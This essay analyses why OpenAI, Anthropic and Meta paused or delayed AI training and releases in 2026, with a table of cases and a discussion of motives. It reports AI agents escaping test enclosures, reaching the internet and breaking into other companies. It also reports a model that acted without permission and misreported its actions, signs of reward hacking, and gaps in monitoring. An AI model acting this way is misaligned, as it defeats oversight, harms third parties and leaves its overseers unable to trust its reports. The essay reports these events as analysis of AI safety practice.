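The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the pause ended on 1 October and that OpenAI announced this on 23 October. Before restarting, OpenAI cut off internet access and told teams of agents to try to break out. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws. By its own account, it met its conditions and found weaknesses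 that it might otherwise have left in place while training continued.

The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. The 11-day figure counts from the first stopped run. If the wider halt began on 25 September, it lasted about six days.

On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do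 with safety and alignment, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It had planned to release an upgrade in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on the original date.

Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google seems not to have announced a comparable halt.

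In the latest case, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety work and, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

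Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair comparison, but the delay looks smaller relative to the speed of Anthropic's work. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company had stopped all its work for six weeks, instead of only some of it, the other 46 weeks of the year at that pace would produce about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

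Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders cannot check that condition.

### Foresight or reaction

The table marks a case as "before" if the company acted before the model or product in question had done any known harm.

| Date | What stopped or waited | Trigger | Length | Known cost | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI: full GPT-2 | Fear of misuse | Nine months | None stated | Before |
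| Spring 2022 | Anthropic: first Claude | Fear of speeding up the field | Until March 2023 | Possibly an early lead in chatbots | Before |
| August 2022 | OpenAI: GPT-4 launch | Testing and refinement | Seven months | None stated | Before |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos Preview training | Signs of reward hacking | Rolled back three days | Three days of training | Before |
| March 2026 | OpenAI: erotic chatbot | Unknown effects on users | Indefinite | None stated | Before |
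| April 2026 | Anthropic: changes to training tasks, most new features | Faulty tasks, weak security | About a month for tasks, longer for features | Work of about 150 product engineers | Before |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: public release of Mythos | Hacking ability | No end date given | None stated | Before |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on latest models | Agents broke into another company | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | "Great cost and delays" | After |
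| July to August 2026 | Anthropic: hacking tests, riskier training | Models entered outside systems | Several weeks for riskier training | None stated | After |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release | Test results | Several weeks | None stated | Before |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use | Agent reached the internet | 6 to 11 days | One model's training abandoned | After a breach, with no known damage |
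| September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results | Replaced on 17 November | One release abandoned | Before |
| September 2026 (disclosed) | Meta: Muse | Safety and security concerns | Not stated | None stated | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Anthropic: pretraining and new releases | No single incident | At least six weeks for pretraining | "Costly delays" | Before |

Ten of the fourteen cases came before harm and three came after it, but these counts are weaker evidence of foresight than they appear because the last column treats each model separately. OpenAI slowed Astra less than a month after other agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it shelved GPT-6.1 eight days after another agent had got past its restrictions. Anthropic's November delay also followed its own incidents, even if none of them directly caused it. Leaving out everything after the July break-in removes all the "after"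 cases and three of the ten "before" cases. The remaining seven "before" cases include the three from before 2025, in which the sacrifice was small or hard to verify.

OpenAI twice stopped training across its most capable models, both times because its controls had failed. It responded more narrowly to test results alone, slowing one model and withholding another.

OpenAI seems to have become more cautious after July. In 2024 it compressed GPT-4o's tests into a week to keep a launch date, whereas in September 2026 it abandoned a launch because of test results. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o passed its tests, and OpenAI might have shelved it too if it had failed. But a company that has just had to explain a break-in has good reason to take the next warning seriously, so reacting to one incident can lead it to think ahead about another.

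The incidents also show that both companies had foreseen that agents might escape, but had not fully guarded against it during the tests designed to measure how dangerous those agents were. OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and main training runs, but not every test in which a model could use tools. It says that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July break-in. Anthropic spent the spring improving its security but, in its own words, missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". In a later assessment, it conceded that its checks before release had given no warning that its models were misaligned to this degree.

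A table of known cases is bound to be incomplete, and the gaps could bias it in either direction. When an agent breaks into another company, the victim may go public, but a precaution stays secret unless the developer describes it. Anthropic gave its fullest account of the February and April measures in August, when it had incidents to explain. Developers may therefore have shown more foresight than the table records. But they also choose which precautions to describe, and there is no victim to contradict their account, so the table could instead overstate their foresight.

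Few of the cases concern the distant future. The main exceptions are the first Claude, the erotic chatbot and a rule Anthropic announced with its November delay, under which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Anthropic says its models cannot yet do this, so it is preparing for something that has not happened.

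### Other motives

Self-interest could explain the July and September halts almost entirely. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has to find out how they are doing it, whether or not its leaders care about long-term consequences. It also risks lawsuits, and its lawyers would presumably advise it to stop whatever was causing the damage. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. No public document shows that legal advice led to a pause, but such advice is normally confidential, so the lack of a document is only weak evidence that it didn't.

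Security failures and legal risk are weaker explanations for the April measures, because no outsider had yet reported a break-in. But the measures also protected Anthropic, because stronger security made it harder to steal Mythos, which the company considered valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to target. Repairing broken training tasks also improves models. GPT-6.1 would have been a poor product as well as a risky one, since customers do not want an assistant that acts without permission and then misreports what it did. A company with little interest in long-run consequences might therefore have made some of the same decisions, though these benefits do not make the decisions insincere.

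Reputation is a plausible motive in the autumn, when both companies were seeking investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering and started trading on 19 November. OpenAI put off its listing until the following year but was raising money privately. Appearing cautious might have reassured investors who had read about AI agents attacking companies. The dates only partly support this theory. Amodei's first essay on slowing down came before the sale, but he announced the delay to pretraining 11 days after trading began, too late to affect the offering price.

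Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The price had been volatile since the debut, so the announcement may not have caused the rise. But if caution does raise a company's value, a delay costs the company less and is therefore weaker evidence of what it would sacrifice. More companies could also afford to delay, which would be good news.

Concern for safety explains some decisions that the other motives do not. Anthropic discarded three days of training over odd notes that no customer would have seen. OpenAI abandoned the model involved in the September incident, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Both losses were small, and neither company seems to have used them for publicity at the time. These decisions suggest that some of the people running training cared about more than liability or the share price.

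### What calls for collective restraint show

Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of "pacing", the industry's preferred word for slowing down. A single company can choose safety over speed when the two conflict, or the whole field can slow down under rules that everyone can verify. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from staff of several leading developers, asks only for the tools for a field-wide slowdown, so it does not require its signatories to slow down now. Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

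According to Condon, President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The signatories therefore had little reason to expect a binding limit soon, which made their request fairly safe to make.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, went further because it included a step Anthropic could take alone. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. In October Anthropic agreed to an independent evaluation by METR, which then published its finding that the company was speeding up. This was awkward because Anthropic was asking everyone to slow down. Opening itself to METR reduced Anthropic's control over its reputation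 but did not slow its work.

Anthropic's waiting period for new models is a rough measure of how much precaution it will take alone. UNN reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but his company adopted one of 14 days. UNN attributes the gap to investors and competition, and Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The gap shows that Anthropic ranks keeping up with its rivals above most of the precaution its chief executive thinks wise. It does not prove that he is insincere, because a rule that binds everyone puts each company at less of a disadvantage than one it follows alone.

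Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. The most advanced developer would meet such a limit first, while its rivals caught up. That makes it riskier for a leader like Anthropic than a rule that slowed everyone equally and so preserved its lead. The limit might still favour the largest companies, which can best afford the safety work needed to continue.

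An executive's support for collective restraint does not reliably match their own company's conduct. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call in September, although former xAI staff have accused the company of neglecting safety. Zuckerberg implied in the same month that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's delay of Muse as an example of a company acting on its own. That delay may also have been a reaction to an incident, since Meta had disclosed in August that Muse had broken into another company's systems during a test.
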